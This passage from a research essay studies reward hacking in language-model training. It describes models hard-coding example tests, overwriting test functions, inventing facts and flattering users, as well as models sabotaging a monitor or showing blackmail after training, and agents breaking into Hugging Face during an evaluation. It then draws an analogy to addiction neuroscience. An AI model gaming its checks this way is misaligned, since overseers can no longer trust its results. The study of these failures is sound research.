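Initial frequency was also a poor predictor of which behaviour would dominate. In the second loophole, the prompt showed a few example tests, and an answer that passed only those still earned full reward. At the start, most answers that exploited this loophole were genuine but flawed attempts at a solution. Answers that hard-coded the examples were much rarer, yet they eventually dominated. A plausible reason is that hard-coding works on almost any problem, so rewarding it on one problem strengthens it on the others, while a particular mistaken algorithm is useful only on the problem it happens to fit.

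SimHack can forecast when a known hack will take over, provided that the hack appears in the reference runs and the planned run draws on the same pool of problems. It can't predict hacks that appear in none of the reference runs.

### Flaws that the model did not exploit

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in the scoring to find out which ones a model exploits. In rubric-based training, a second language model scores each answer against written criteria. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature that should not affect its score. The four features were particular words, a fixed layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions, which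 made eight settings.

The model exploited the bonus in six of the tasks. It did not learn to add blessings when following instructions, or to use the fixed layout when answering health questions. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that these behaviours were too rare on those two tasks, and that the model might have needed many more training steps to discover them.

The hypothesis is more convincing for the blessings. When Wang and colleagues asked for them directly, Qwen3-4B produced them in 98.67% of 300 trials, so it was able to write them. A kind wish also comes more naturally at the end of a health answer than in a response to an arbitrary instruction. The model produced the fixed layout in only 66% of trials, so difficulty may have contributed in that case. Adding a few examples of the missing behaviour to the training data would test the hypothesis more directly, by showing whether exploitation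 then begins.

Onset in the other six settings ranged from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues relate this to how often each feature accompanied good answers during the first 60 steps. They measure this with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer does. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
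| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Fixed layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

Features with low odds ratios took much longer to spread, although there were only six runs and the order was not perfect. Rewarding good work also reinforces whatever tends to appear alongside it. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, so the reward for quality worked against the bonus. This makes D smaller, and a small D delays onset just as a small p does. A larger bonus made onset earlier, but features with lower odds ratios still took longer.

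Once the model had discovered a feature, how fast it spread depended on how easily the model could produce it. In five of the six settings, the feature became much more common within 100 steps of onset. The exception was the fixed layout, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring answers. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made almost no difference to this speed.

### A well-rewarded hack that faded

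In one experiment, the hack did not last even though it was neither rare nor poorly rewarded. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes seven attempts to make a small Qwen model learn a hack in Wordle, a game in which players guess a hidden word and get coloured clues after each guess. The training reward came from the clues, so a hack would mean collecting more clue points while getting worse at finding the word quickly.

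In the first attempts, hacking could earn at most about 0.04 points more than ordinary good play, and some runs simply produced better players. For the sixth attempt, the experimenter changed the scoring so that points added up over the whole game and clues for letters in the wrong place counted for more. A player who dragged out the game could then realistically collect 3.2 to 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 to 2.1 for a fast solver.

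Before this run, the experimenter checked 200 games played by the starting model, which had already learned ordinary play by copying a scripted player. Two-turn games earned about 1.06 points on average, and six-turn games about 2.00. The model was therefore already playing some of the longer, higher-scoring games that training could reinforce.

The hack did appear partway through training. Around the 60th to 80th group of games, the average game lengthened to 5.38 turns and then to 6.00, and the reward rose too. By the 100th group, the average had fallen back to 3.75 turns. The final model's clue score was almost the same as the starting model's. In the seventh attempt, the experimenter removed the KL penalty, but the model still didn't develop a lasting hack.

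The hack's rarity cannot explain why the sixth attempt failed, but the training was short, and noisy updates could have pushed the model away from the hack before it became established. Each attempt also used a single random seed and a model with half a billion parameters. A longer run with larger batches might well have ended differently.

The small model could play in the hacking style. The experimenter wrote a program that played for clue points and trained the model to copy its moves. One model trained this way solved only 12.5% of its games but scored 0.521 clue points per turn, compared with about 0.4 for the models trained by reinforcement. Copying examples skipped both the search for the hack and its slow amplification.

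### Settling on an exploit too early

Exploration also lets a learner find better alternatives to a hack, so a model that explores too little can get stuck with the hack. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters in text versions of small grid worlds designed for testing AI safety.

In one of these worlds, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns reward for crossing certain tiles in the right direction. The models learned to move the boat back and forth over a single tile. The 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models ended with a measured reward of about 22, but their score for actual progress, which they never saw during training, was near zero. According to Çağatan and Zhao, the models never sampled the policy of completing laps.

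They attribute this to the models' initial competence. A model that can read the grid heads straight for the nearest reward, finds the exploit at once, and has little reason to try anything else. The result was similar in a second world, where a shortcut is penalized only when a supervisor is present. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut, but the model still settled on it. Small entropy bonuses made no difference, and larger ones made the model's output incoherent.

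More exploration might not have helped much in the boat world, however. In the same study, a much larger Qwen model completed laps without any training on the task and earned a measured reward of about 24, close to the 22 that the trained models earned from the exploit. Even if the smaller models had discovered laps, the training reward would have done little to move them away from the exploit. In the supervisor world, the shortcut earns more reward whenever the supervisor is absent.

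A third world offers better evidence that too little exploration can trap a learner. The agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into water, and the measured reward matches what the designers intended. The smaller models mistook water for the goal. Falling in ended the episode quickly, and since every step carried a small penalty, this scored better than wandering aimlessly. Training reinforced this behavior, although reaching the real goal would have scored far higher. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model found the goal and earned close to the maximum, but the others did not do so reliably. Çağatan and Zhao compared only four attempts at a time, which gives a rare good attempt few chances to appear.

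### What makes a first attempt more likely

A model's base rate for a hack depends on its prompt. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the model would have had little chance of replacing the test function if the prompt hadn't named it. For the second loophole that Deng and colleagues studied, the prompt encouraged the hack more strongly by asking for the simplest possible code that passed the examples shown. EleutherAI gave the strongest encouragement of the three by explicitly asking the model to look for hacks.

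By the 1/p rule, a hint that raises a hack's base rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 would make the hack spread about a hundred times sooner. Prompts can also make a hack less likely. When Çağatan and Zhao told one of the larger models that its goal in the boat world was to complete laps, the model's score for actual progress rose from about −9 to 22 without any training.

A model can also find a hack by learning from its earlier attempts within a single conversation. It tries a task, receives a score, writes down what might have gone wrong, and tries again with all of this still in its context. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid and colleagues tested this on models that are now old. Repeated reflection led to hacking strategies that had never appeared in 10,000 single attempts.

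If 10,000 independent attempts produce no hacks, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only base rates above about 1 in 3,300. Reflection changes the number of attempts and also makes each new attempt depend on what failed before, so the chance of a hack can rise from one attempt to the next. In that case, the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, would understate the chance of at least one hack. If developers then train the model on its best-scoring attempts, a hack found this way can become a lasting habit.

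A longer memory doesn't always make a model explore more. Çağatan and Zhao increased the number of past steps their model could see from 2 to 10, and it settled on the same shortcut. The shortcut already earned a good score, so the extra history contained no failures that might have prompted the model to try something else.

An agent may also get hacks from other agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Deng and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that developers can't count on closing every loophole in advance. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

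When agents can communicate, the rate at which an isolated agent discovers a hack is a poor guide to how many agents will use it. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering an exploit alone. Without communication, only one agent will use it on average. But there is about a 63% chance that at least one agent discovers it, and an agent that can communicate can pass it on to all the others. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so it isn't evidence of what training would have reinforced. But if agents shared discoveries during training, a single discovery could lead to hundreds of rewarded rollouts in the same batch, largely eliminating the long period in which use of the hack grows slowly.

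## What happens when hacking samples are removed, penalised or permitted

If training reinforces a hack only through rewarded samples, removing those samples should stop the hack from spreading. Experimenters can test this by changing how training treats a hack after the model produces it.

One option is to close the loophole so the hack earns no reward, as in the comparison run of the Qwen3-4B experiment. Another is *screening*, which leaves the loophole open but drops flagged rollouts from the update. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* explains that with GRPO, a screened rollout doesn't count towards its group's average and adds nothing to the reward-driven gradient. A third option, *penalising*, keeps the flagged rollout in the group but subtracts points from its reward, so the update can make the hack less likely.

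### Perfect labels

Running the real tests as well as the model's own made it possible to label every hack in the Qwen3-4B experiments correctly. Each intervention was run with three training seeds. The penalty was 3 points, the same as the reward for passing the tests.

Hacking stayed at about 0% with penalties and rose to 0.9% with screening, compared with 79% without any intervention. Most of this result fits the idea that exploration is a precondition for hacking. But the 0.9% surprised the experimenters, because no full hack had contributed to any update.

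Their explanation is that screening removed only full hacks, meaning answers that failed the real tests but passed the model's own. If the model overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, the answer stayed in the update with full reward. Answers that failed the model's own tests stayed in too. These related behaviours kept becoming more common, and a model that habitually overwrites the tests produces a full hack whenever its solution is wrong.

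Screening may even have favoured overwriting. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems whether or not it overwrites the tests, and its fake tests always pass. With 0.5 points for format and 3 for passing, an ordinary answer earns 1.1 points on average. Screening removes the 80% of overwriting answers that are wrong, and the rest all earn 3.5. Training would therefore still reinforce overwriting, though only about a fifth as strongly as without screening, because only a fifth of the overwriting answers remain.

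The penalty avoids this problem because a full hack earns 3.5 points and loses 3, leaving 0.5, the same as an ordinary wrong answer. Answers that overwrite therefore average 1.1, like all the others. With perfect labels, the penalty produces the same rewards as closing the loophole, so it isn't surprising that the two worked about equally well.

The later paper on monitor-based interventions repeated the screening test with ten seeds and 400 steps instead of three seeds and 200 steps. Hacking emerged in four of the ten runs, even though screening with perfect labels again removed every full hack. The paper explains this in the same way as the earlier result. In the run it examines, most of the answers left after screening had overwritten the tests without counting as full hacks.

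The original 0.9% was therefore too optimistic. If screening cuts the push towards hacking to a fifth, a hack that normally takes 80 to 100 steps to spread would need 400 to 500, and most 200-step runs would end too early to show it. This estimate is rough because it ignores GRPO's rescaling and the model's improvement at honest work during training.

These failures are consistent with the exploration condition, because screening removed every rewarded full hack but left plenty of rewarded test overwriting. To stop a behaviour by screening, developers have to remove every sample that contains the reinforced part of it, which may cover much more than the behaviour they want to prevent.

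The later paper tests a broader filter in two other tasks, using a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. In the medical chat task, the paper combines screening with a lower threshold for flagging answers and an easier set of questions. Sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to about the level of training without the loophole, and performance fell by 1.2 points. The other task rewarded biographies for containing many facts, and the model learned to invent them. The same approach reduced hacking by only 9 points there, and the probe caught about 30% of the hacks that emerged.

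### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Developers rarely have perfect labels, so the Qwen3-4B experiments also tested labels that had been flipped at random, leaving 90% or 70% correct. Penalties still limited hacking better than screening did, but they harmed coding performance more.

With 90% accurate labels, a hack receives 0.5 points nine times out of ten and the full 3.5 points otherwise, for an average of 0.8. A wrong answer receives less, so hacking can still grow on problems the model can't solve. This happened in one of the three penalised runs, where a few hacks escaped the penalty at around step 50 and about 20% of rollouts were hacks by step 100. Hacking averaged 15% across the three trained models.

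A larger penalty might have prevented this. The experimenters calculate that subtracting 4 points instead of 3 would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but every honest answer flagged by mistake would also lose 4 points.

Whether hacking pays also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. Let a be the accuracy of the labels and h the chance that an honest attempt solves the problem. With a 3-point penalty, the average rewards are

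hack: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3h − 3(1 − a)

Hacking earns more than honest attempts whenever the model's success rate, h, is below 2(1 − a), where a is the accuracy of the labels. With 90% accurate labels, the threshold is 20%, about the model's success rate when training began. With 70% accurate labels, it is 60%. The later paper puts the success rate at about 35% when hacking breaks out. At that rate, with 90% accurate labels, honest attempts earn an average of 1.25 points and hacks earn 0.8. By this calculation, 90% accuracy should usually be enough to prevent hacking once the model has improved a little, but 70% accuracy should eventually fail to prevent it.

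The three-seed results don't match this neatly. The only penalised run that ended with more than 20% hacking had 90% accurate labels, not 70%. Chance could easily explain this with so few runs. The training may also have been too short for hacking to take hold despite the less accurate labels. At a success rate of 20%, labels that are 70% accurate reduce the advantage of hacking from 2.4 points to 1.2, which would roughly double the time hacking takes to spread and delay its onset until near the end of a 200-step run. With more seeds and longer training, the later paper found less hacking when the simulated labels were more accurate.

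Under screening, each false alarm removes an honest answer, so the update uses fewer rollouts and any hack the monitor misses has more influence. Across all the simulated and real monitors in the first experiment, four screened runs ended with more than 20% hacking, compared with one penalised run.

Models trained with less accurate labels were also worse at coding. The correlation between label accuracy and final coding performance was 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. At the same label accuracy, screened models solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised ones (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). GRPO assigns one reward to a whole answer, so a mistaken penalty also discourages the good code in that answer, while mistaken screening only leaves the answer out of training.

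With perfect labels, both interventions produced models that were better at programming than those trained with the loophole closed. The penalty result is puzzling because penalties should have produced the same rewards as closing the loophole. The experimenters wondered whether models also waste effort on test functions when there is no loophole to exploit. The prompts also differed, since only the loophole version named the test function. The later paper is less encouraging overall, and concludes that none of its interventions fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

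Making the problems easier to solve honestly also changes the comparison, and it requires no labels. In the later paper, all the unmonitored runs hacked on the standard problems, but only 60% did on an easier set where the model began with a success rate of 49%. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on average. Extending training on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the runs that stayed honest were not just slow to hack. This fits the update rule, under which a hack gains little on problems the model already solves.

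### Permitting the hack during training

*Inoculation prompting* takes the opposite approach. During training, developers use a prompt that asks for the hack or describes it as acceptable, then remove the prompt before deployment. This is meant to change what the model learns from each rewarded hack. It can't work by limiting exposure, because the prompt usually makes hacking more frequent in training.

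One possible explanation is that the prompt leaves the model less to learn. Raising the probability of a hack from 1 in 1,000 to 99% requires increasing its logit by about 11.5. If the prompt already makes the model hack half the time, an increase of 4.6 is enough, and less of the change may carry over when the prompt is removed. Training may also tie the behaviour to the prompt, so that the model learns to hack when it has permission. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work that attributes part of the effect to training under a fixed prompt, whatever its wording.

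In the Qwen3-4B experiment, inoculation gave modest protection that varied greatly from run to run. Some models rarely hacked after the prompt was removed, while others had learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt told the model that its sole objective was to pass the tests and explained how to replace them. It also caused the largest loss in coding performance.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a much clearer result with arithmetic puzzles. Two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters hacked nearly 100% of the time under a training prompt that described the loophole, and almost never when the description was removed. An explicit description may help, since the best prompt for Qwen3-4B also contained one. But that prompt gave only partial protection, so the choice of model and task probably matters too.

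Even when inoculation works, the model can still learn the hack and use it when a request resembles the inoculation prompt. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming solutions that hard-coded the test shown in the prompt. Without inoculation, the model did this on 96.3% of new problems. With inoculation and some clean examples mixed in, the figure fell to 4.9%. But when the request included the inoculation prompt or a close variant, the inoculated model hard-coded 75.6% of its answers, compared with 31.5% for the original model.

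Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the English prompt with an invented token that users can't type, and removed the token after training. The same requests then produced hard-coding 29.7% of the time, about as often as in the original model. Restoring the token in their fine-tuned models brought the unwanted behaviour back, so this method hides it without deleting it. They also tested *gradient routing*, which directs the updates from flagged examples into separate parameters and then deletes those parameters. It often suppressed unwanted behaviour more thoroughly, but sometimes removed useful behaviour too.

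Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic intended the backup to limit *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations.

### Permission given in advance

A prompt protects a model only in training that the developer controls. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a model could be inoculated beforehand. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a legitimate way to help developers find flaws. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, using a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat.

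The documents appeared to work at first, as the model described hacking favourably, defended that view in debates, and approved of the kinds of hacks it would later be trained on. But after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had never read the documents. On a combined measure of misconduct, which included blackmail and framing a colleague, the runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking runs without documents or inoculation. Ordinary inoculation prompting kept the scores close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

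Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning began, because the documents alone made the model more likely to sabotage a monitoring system. When Jose and Stastny left out the sabotage test, the remaining tests still showed a clear difference. More frequent hacking doesn't explain the difference, since the hacking models reached a hacking rate of nearly 100% with or without the documents. But the model learned to hack sooner with the documents. They described the hacks as well as approving of them, so they may have made the first attempts more likely.

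Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents could create new associations but were too weak to overcome an existing one between hacking and bad character. To test this, they wrote documents that linked hacking to consequentialism, the view that an action's outcomes determine whether it is right. A model trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions after it learned to hack.

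The main experiment used one model, one training environment and a set of documents that was tiny compared with the pretraining text. A larger or more specific set might have worked better. Jose and Stastny also acknowledge that inoculation prompting isn't fully reliable, since a separate replication found no measurable benefit from it. Still, their result is a reason not to judge an intervention by what the model says about hacking, because a model can express approval of hacking and still learn something quite different when it is rewarded for hacking.

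### Blocking a drug's reward in people

A medicine can't erase a person's past opioid use, but it can remove much of the reward from the next dose. Naltrexone is an *opioid antagonist*, meaning it occupies the receptors that heroin and morphine activate but does not activate them itself. While enough of it is in the body, an ordinary dose of heroin produces little or no high.

This resembles closing a loophole after the model has learned to use it. The person can still take the drug, but expects a high that doesn't come. The resulting negative prediction error should weaken the habit, a process called *extinction*. Disulfiram, which makes people feel ill when they drink alcohol, is closer to a penalty.

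Extinction requires the person to take the drug while naltrexone is blocking its reward. Someone who takes naltrexone and abstains doesn't get the chance to learn that the drug is no longer rewarding, although naltrexone may still help by reducing craving or making the drug seem pointless.

Evidence from alcohol treatment fits this account. Alcohol's rewarding effects depend partly on the brain's own opioids, so naltrexone can blunt them. Volpicelli and colleagues (1992), in *Naltrexone in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence*, gave 70 men naltrexone or a placebo. Over 12 weeks, 23% of the naltrexone group relapsed, compared with 54% of the placebo group. The difference was larger among the 36 men who drank at all, with 50% of those on naltrexone relapsing, compared with 95% of those on the placebo. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the group was small and wasn't selected at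 random.

Naltrexone tablets have a much poorer record for opioid addiction, even though they block the drug more directly. *Oral Naltrexone Maintenance Treatment for Opioid Dependence* (Minozzi et al., 2011) reviewed 13 trials with 1,158 participants and found no clear advantage over a placebo or no medication in keeping people in treatment and off opioids. Only 28% of participants stayed in treatment. Results were better in trials that enforced adherence.

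A person can undo the block and restore the high by skipping tablets for a few days, and the high can then reinforce the decision to stop treatment. A model in training has no such choice, because the developer decides how to score every rollout.

Monthly injections give people fewer chances to stop taking naltrexone. *Injectable Extended-Release Naltrexone for Opioid Dependence* (Krupitsky et al., 2011) compared them with placebo injections in 250 people in Russia. The median participant on naltrexone had confirmed abstinence in 90% of weeks, compared with 35% on the placebo. Such a large difference suggests that tablets have had weak results more because people miss doses than because naltrexone fails to block opioids.

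Some patients don't benefit from naltrexone injections because they can't start them. Naltrexone triggers withdrawal in anyone who still has opioids in their body, so patients must first stop using for about a week or more. In a US trial of 570 people, Lee and colleagues (2018) compared the injections with buprenorphine-naloxone, whose main ingredient partly activates opioid receptors instead of just blocking them. About 28% of the naltrexone group never started treatment, compared with 6% of the buprenorphine group. Over 24 weeks, 65% of the naltrexone group and 57% of the buprenorphine group relapsed. Among those who started treatment, relapse rates were similar.

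Stopping naltrexone is also dangerous. People lose their tolerance to opioids while they are not using them, so a dose they once handled routinely can kill them after the block wears off.

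## What the first doses of a drug teach the human brain

Naltrexone helps people whose brains have already learned from opioids. An account of how the brain learns from reward is needed to explain what these people learned from their first doses, and what someone who has never taken an opioid has not learned. The leading account comes from *temporal-difference learning*, a method computer scientists developed for machines. Neuroscientists later noticed that its central quantity behaves much like the activity of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger that addictive drugs increase.

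### Learning to predict a reward

A temporal-difference learner keeps a running estimate of how much reward is still to come. At each moment, it compares what it expected a moment ago with what it has since received and now expects. Kakade and Dayan, in *Dopamine Bonuses*, write this prediction error as

δ(t) = r(t) + v(t + 1) − v(t)

At time t, the learner receives reward r(t) and predicts that its total reward from then on will be v(t). One moment later, its prediction is v(t + 1). The learner changes v(t) by the error times a *learning rate*, which sets how much each experience affects the prediction.

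Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits a moment, and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. The learning rate is 0.1 and all the predictions start at zero.

1. On the first trial, the light has no effect, because the monkey expects nothing from the wait that follows it. The juice produces an error of 1, so the value of the wait rises to 0.1.
2. On the second trial, the monkey goes from a light worth 0 to a wait worth 0.1. This small improvement raises the value of the light to 0.01. The juice now beats the prediction by only 0.9, and the value of the wait rises to 0.19.
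3. On the third trial, the step from light to wait brings an improvement of 0.18, so the light rises to 0.028 and the wait to 0.271.

After enough trials, the light and the wait are both worth almost 1. The juice no longer produces an error, because the monkey fully expects it. The light does, because the monkey can't predict when it will come on, and its expectation jumps from 0 to 1 when it does. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is −1.

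In the same way, value that starts with cocaine's effects could spread back to the sight of the powder, then to the friend who supplies it and the room where they meet.

### Dopamine neurons as a teaching signal

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded these three patterns in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) reviews the recordings. An unexpected reward made the neurons fire in a burst. Once the animal had learned that a cue predicted the reward, the burst came at the cue, and the reward had little or no effect. If the predicted reward didn't come, firing fell below its normal rate. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that these changes carry the prediction error to the parts of the brain that learn from it.

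The firing of dopamine neurons doesn't perfectly match reward prediction errors. These neurons fire only about two to four times a second at rest, so their firing can't fall far, and the dip after a missing reward is much smaller than the burst after a surprising one. Some also respond to painful or merely striking events. Later work, including *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine is involved in learning about events that bring no reward.

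The recordings alone can't show that dopamine causes learning. The best evidence that it does is an experiment on *blocking* described by Keiflin and Janak. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts sugar, and a light is then added to the tone, the rat learns little about the light because there is no prediction error to learn from. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues used light pulses to activate dopamine neurons at the moment the rats received the expected sugar. These rats did learn about the new cue, while rats that received the same stimulation between trials did not.

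Steinberg's rats learned from an artificial error, produced while the real reward was as expected. An addictive drug might produce a similar error every time a person takes it. When rats learn to press a lever for food, their dopamine response to the food shrinks as they come to expect it. When they learn to press for cocaine, a cue for the drug comes to trigger dopamine too, but the response to the drug itself persists even after the rats have learned the task well. That response is also slower and longer than the response to food, and poorly synchronised with the animal's actions.

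### An error that learning cannot cancel

Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), turned this difference into a model of addiction. When the learner moves from situation S_k to situation S_l, the prediction error is

δ = max{γ^d [R(S_l) + V(S_l)] − V(S_k) + D(S_l), D(S_l)}

and the value of the earlier situation changes by

V(S_k) ← V(S_k) + ηδ

R is the ordinary reward, V is learned value, and η is the learning rate. γ^d is the discount for a delay d. D is the dopamine surge a drug causes directly, and it is zero for everything else.

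The *max* is essential to the model because it keeps the error from falling below D, however much the learner expects. Without it, D would work like a small extra reward. The learner would come to expect it, the error would shrink to zero, and the value would level off.

The table compares a natural reward of 1, a drug term of 0.5, and a drug that provides both. The calculations use a learning rate of 0.1, ignore delay, and assume that nothing of value follows the reward.

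| Times experienced | Natural reward of 1 | Drug term of 0.5 alone | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.48 |

The natural reward levels off at 1. The drug term keeps growing by at least 0.05 with every dose, so after 20 doses it is at least as large as the natural reward can ever be.

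The first row is the exploration condition in Redish's notation. With no doses, the drug-specific value stays at zero, however large D is.

A drug term (D) of 0.5 is useful for arithmetic but much larger than the one Redish used. In his simulations, the drug brought an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of 0.025. At a learning rate of 0.1, ten doses of that drug give a value of about 0.67, compared with 0.65 for a natural reward of the same size. The value would take more than 430 doses to reach 2. The first doses therefore teach almost exactly what a good meal would, and D, which learning can't cancel, matters only after hundreds of repetitions. Redish intended ordinary reward to drive early use and compulsion to develop gradually.

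The model accounts for several facts about addiction. In the simulations, how often the learner chose the drug depended on how often it had taken it before and how good the alternative was. The alternative also affects the choices of animals offered cocaine or food and of people offered cocaine or money. When the cost rose, the simulated learners cut back on both drugs and natural rewards, but less steeply on drugs (a slope of −0.8 against −1.5). Redish also predicted that experienced animals would show two dopamine responses, one to the cue and one to the drug. Recordings from rats taking cocaine support this, although *Disordered gambling*, a review of behavioural addiction, describes the tests in humans as more equivocal.

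### Why the runaway version is probably wrong

Redish also predicted that blocking wouldn't occur with cocaine, because in the model the drug always produces a positive error, but this prediction failed. Suppose a tone already fully predicts the drug and a light is then added. With a drug term of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the light should still gain at least 0.05 in value with each pairing.

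Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, found blocking in rats: previous learning about one cocaine cue interfered with learning about another, much as it does with food. Rats can evidently come to expect cocaine so well that the expectation limits further learning.

Doses smaller than expected are another problem for Redish's model. In its equation, even a weak dose produces a positive error, so a smaller dose than usual should still strengthen the behaviour a little. In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) tested this prediction. Reviewing the evidence in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) note that animals press a lever less when a drug reward is smaller than they expect, which suggests that drugs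 can produce negative errors too.

Lehmann and colleagues also tested the model's central idea, that dopamine neurons come to respond more strongly to drug cues than to other cues. They played male rats one sound that predicted sugar, another that predicted an infusion of remifentanil, a very short-acting opioid, and a third that predicted nothing. They then compared how the same neurons responded to each sound. In the 21 dopamine neurons they analysed from opioid-exposed rats, responses to the sugar and opioid cues did not differ significantly.

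When Lehmann and colleagues made the rats work increasingly hard for each reward, the rats kept going longer for remifentanil than for sugar, so a weak dose doesn't explain this result. A second experiment, at a different institution, used the same water reward on both kinds of trial and added the opioid on one kind. The dopamine responses to the two cues were again similar, although the rats' behaviour was more reactive to the drug cue.

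The opioid had changed the neurons more generally. Compared with neurons in four rats that had never received it, they responded more strongly to the sugar cue, the sugar itself, and even the sound that predicted nothing. The comparison involves few animals and only one kind of drug, but it is the most direct test so far of a claim that researchers had repeated for twenty years, and the results did not support that claim.

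Redish suggested that dopamine might become about 1% less effective with each dose, which would keep the value of a drug from growing without limit. In the worked example, the value from the drug term alone would level off at about 5. The same factor would apply to everything else, so after 100 doses an ordinary reward would have about 37% of its original effect. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) made a related change to the model, raising the level of reward a person needs after long drug use. The revised version does allow blocking with cocaine.

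The exploration condition depends little on which version is right. Blocking shows that learning about cocaine can slow or stop, but some learning has to happen first. The objections do weaken the idea that a few doses set off a process that must end in addiction. If cocaine's value levels off like that of other rewards, even at a high level, a person could take the drug several times and still value other things more.

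### Craving that grows without more pleasure

In 1993, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed a different explanation, *incentive sensitization*. It rests on a distinction between "wanting" a reward, the pull that it and its cues exert, and "liking" it, the pleasure of having it. We usually want what we like, but either can occur without the other. The review *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction* links wanting to dopamine and liking to the brain's own opioids.

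According to incentive-sensitization theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more responsive, and the change can last a long time. Cues for the drug then produce stronger wanting, even if enjoyment of the drug stays the same or declines. Robinson and Berridge still defend this view in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2025). They add that only some people are vulnerable, and discuss patients with Parkinson's disease who develop addiction-like behaviour while taking medicines that act on dopamine.

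Animal studies give the theory a plausible mechanism. Keiflin and Janak describe experiments in which rats that had given themselves cocaine had stronger excitatory connections onto their dopamine neurons for at least three months. Working for food had the same effect for only seven days. Morphine, nicotine and alcohol also strengthened these connections, but non-addictive drugs did not.

The two theories explain a sudden craving differently. In Redish's model, a cue's value changes only when the learner experiences what follows it. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) propose that a cue's pull depends on both what a person has learned and the state of their brain when they meet the cue again. In the simplest version, the state multiplies the learned value. A cue with a learned value of 0.65 would have a pull of 1.3 when the system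 was twice as responsive, even if the person hadn't touched the drug for a year. For someone who had never taken the drug, the cue's learned value would be zero, and so would its pull.

Incentive sensitization therefore depends on exposure in two ways. Drug use has to make the system more responsive, and the person has to learn which cues go with the drug.

The results of Lehmann and colleagues fit the first part of this better than they fit Redish's model, since opioid exposure made the rats' neurons more responsive in general. They don't explain why a person would crave heroin rather than sugar. That may depend on how the neurons' targets respond to the signal, or on differences that recordings from dopamine cells don't detect. Keiflin and Janak point out that a more responsive dopamine system could also strengthen the teaching signal, so each dose would produce more learning than the last.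 Sensitization and prediction errors could both contribute.

### First doses as people remember them

Many people who become addicted to opioids didn't enjoy them at first, and both theories allow for this. Redish stresses that the prediction error is an internal signal distinct from pleasure, and incentive sensitization separates wanting from liking.

Zhu, Yan and colleagues interviewed 425 people in a methadone programme in Xi'an, China, for *Dopamine D1 Receptor Gene Variation Modulates Opioid Dependence Risk by Affecting Transition* (2013). Of the 394 who described their first use, 64% remembered no comfortable effect. They felt sick or dizzy, for example, or noticed nothing. Of 396 people, 53% said they often felt strong pleasure after becoming dependent.

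A good first experience didn't seem to make people become dependent faster either. The median time from first use to dependence was 60 days for those who had enjoyed their first dose and 30 days for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

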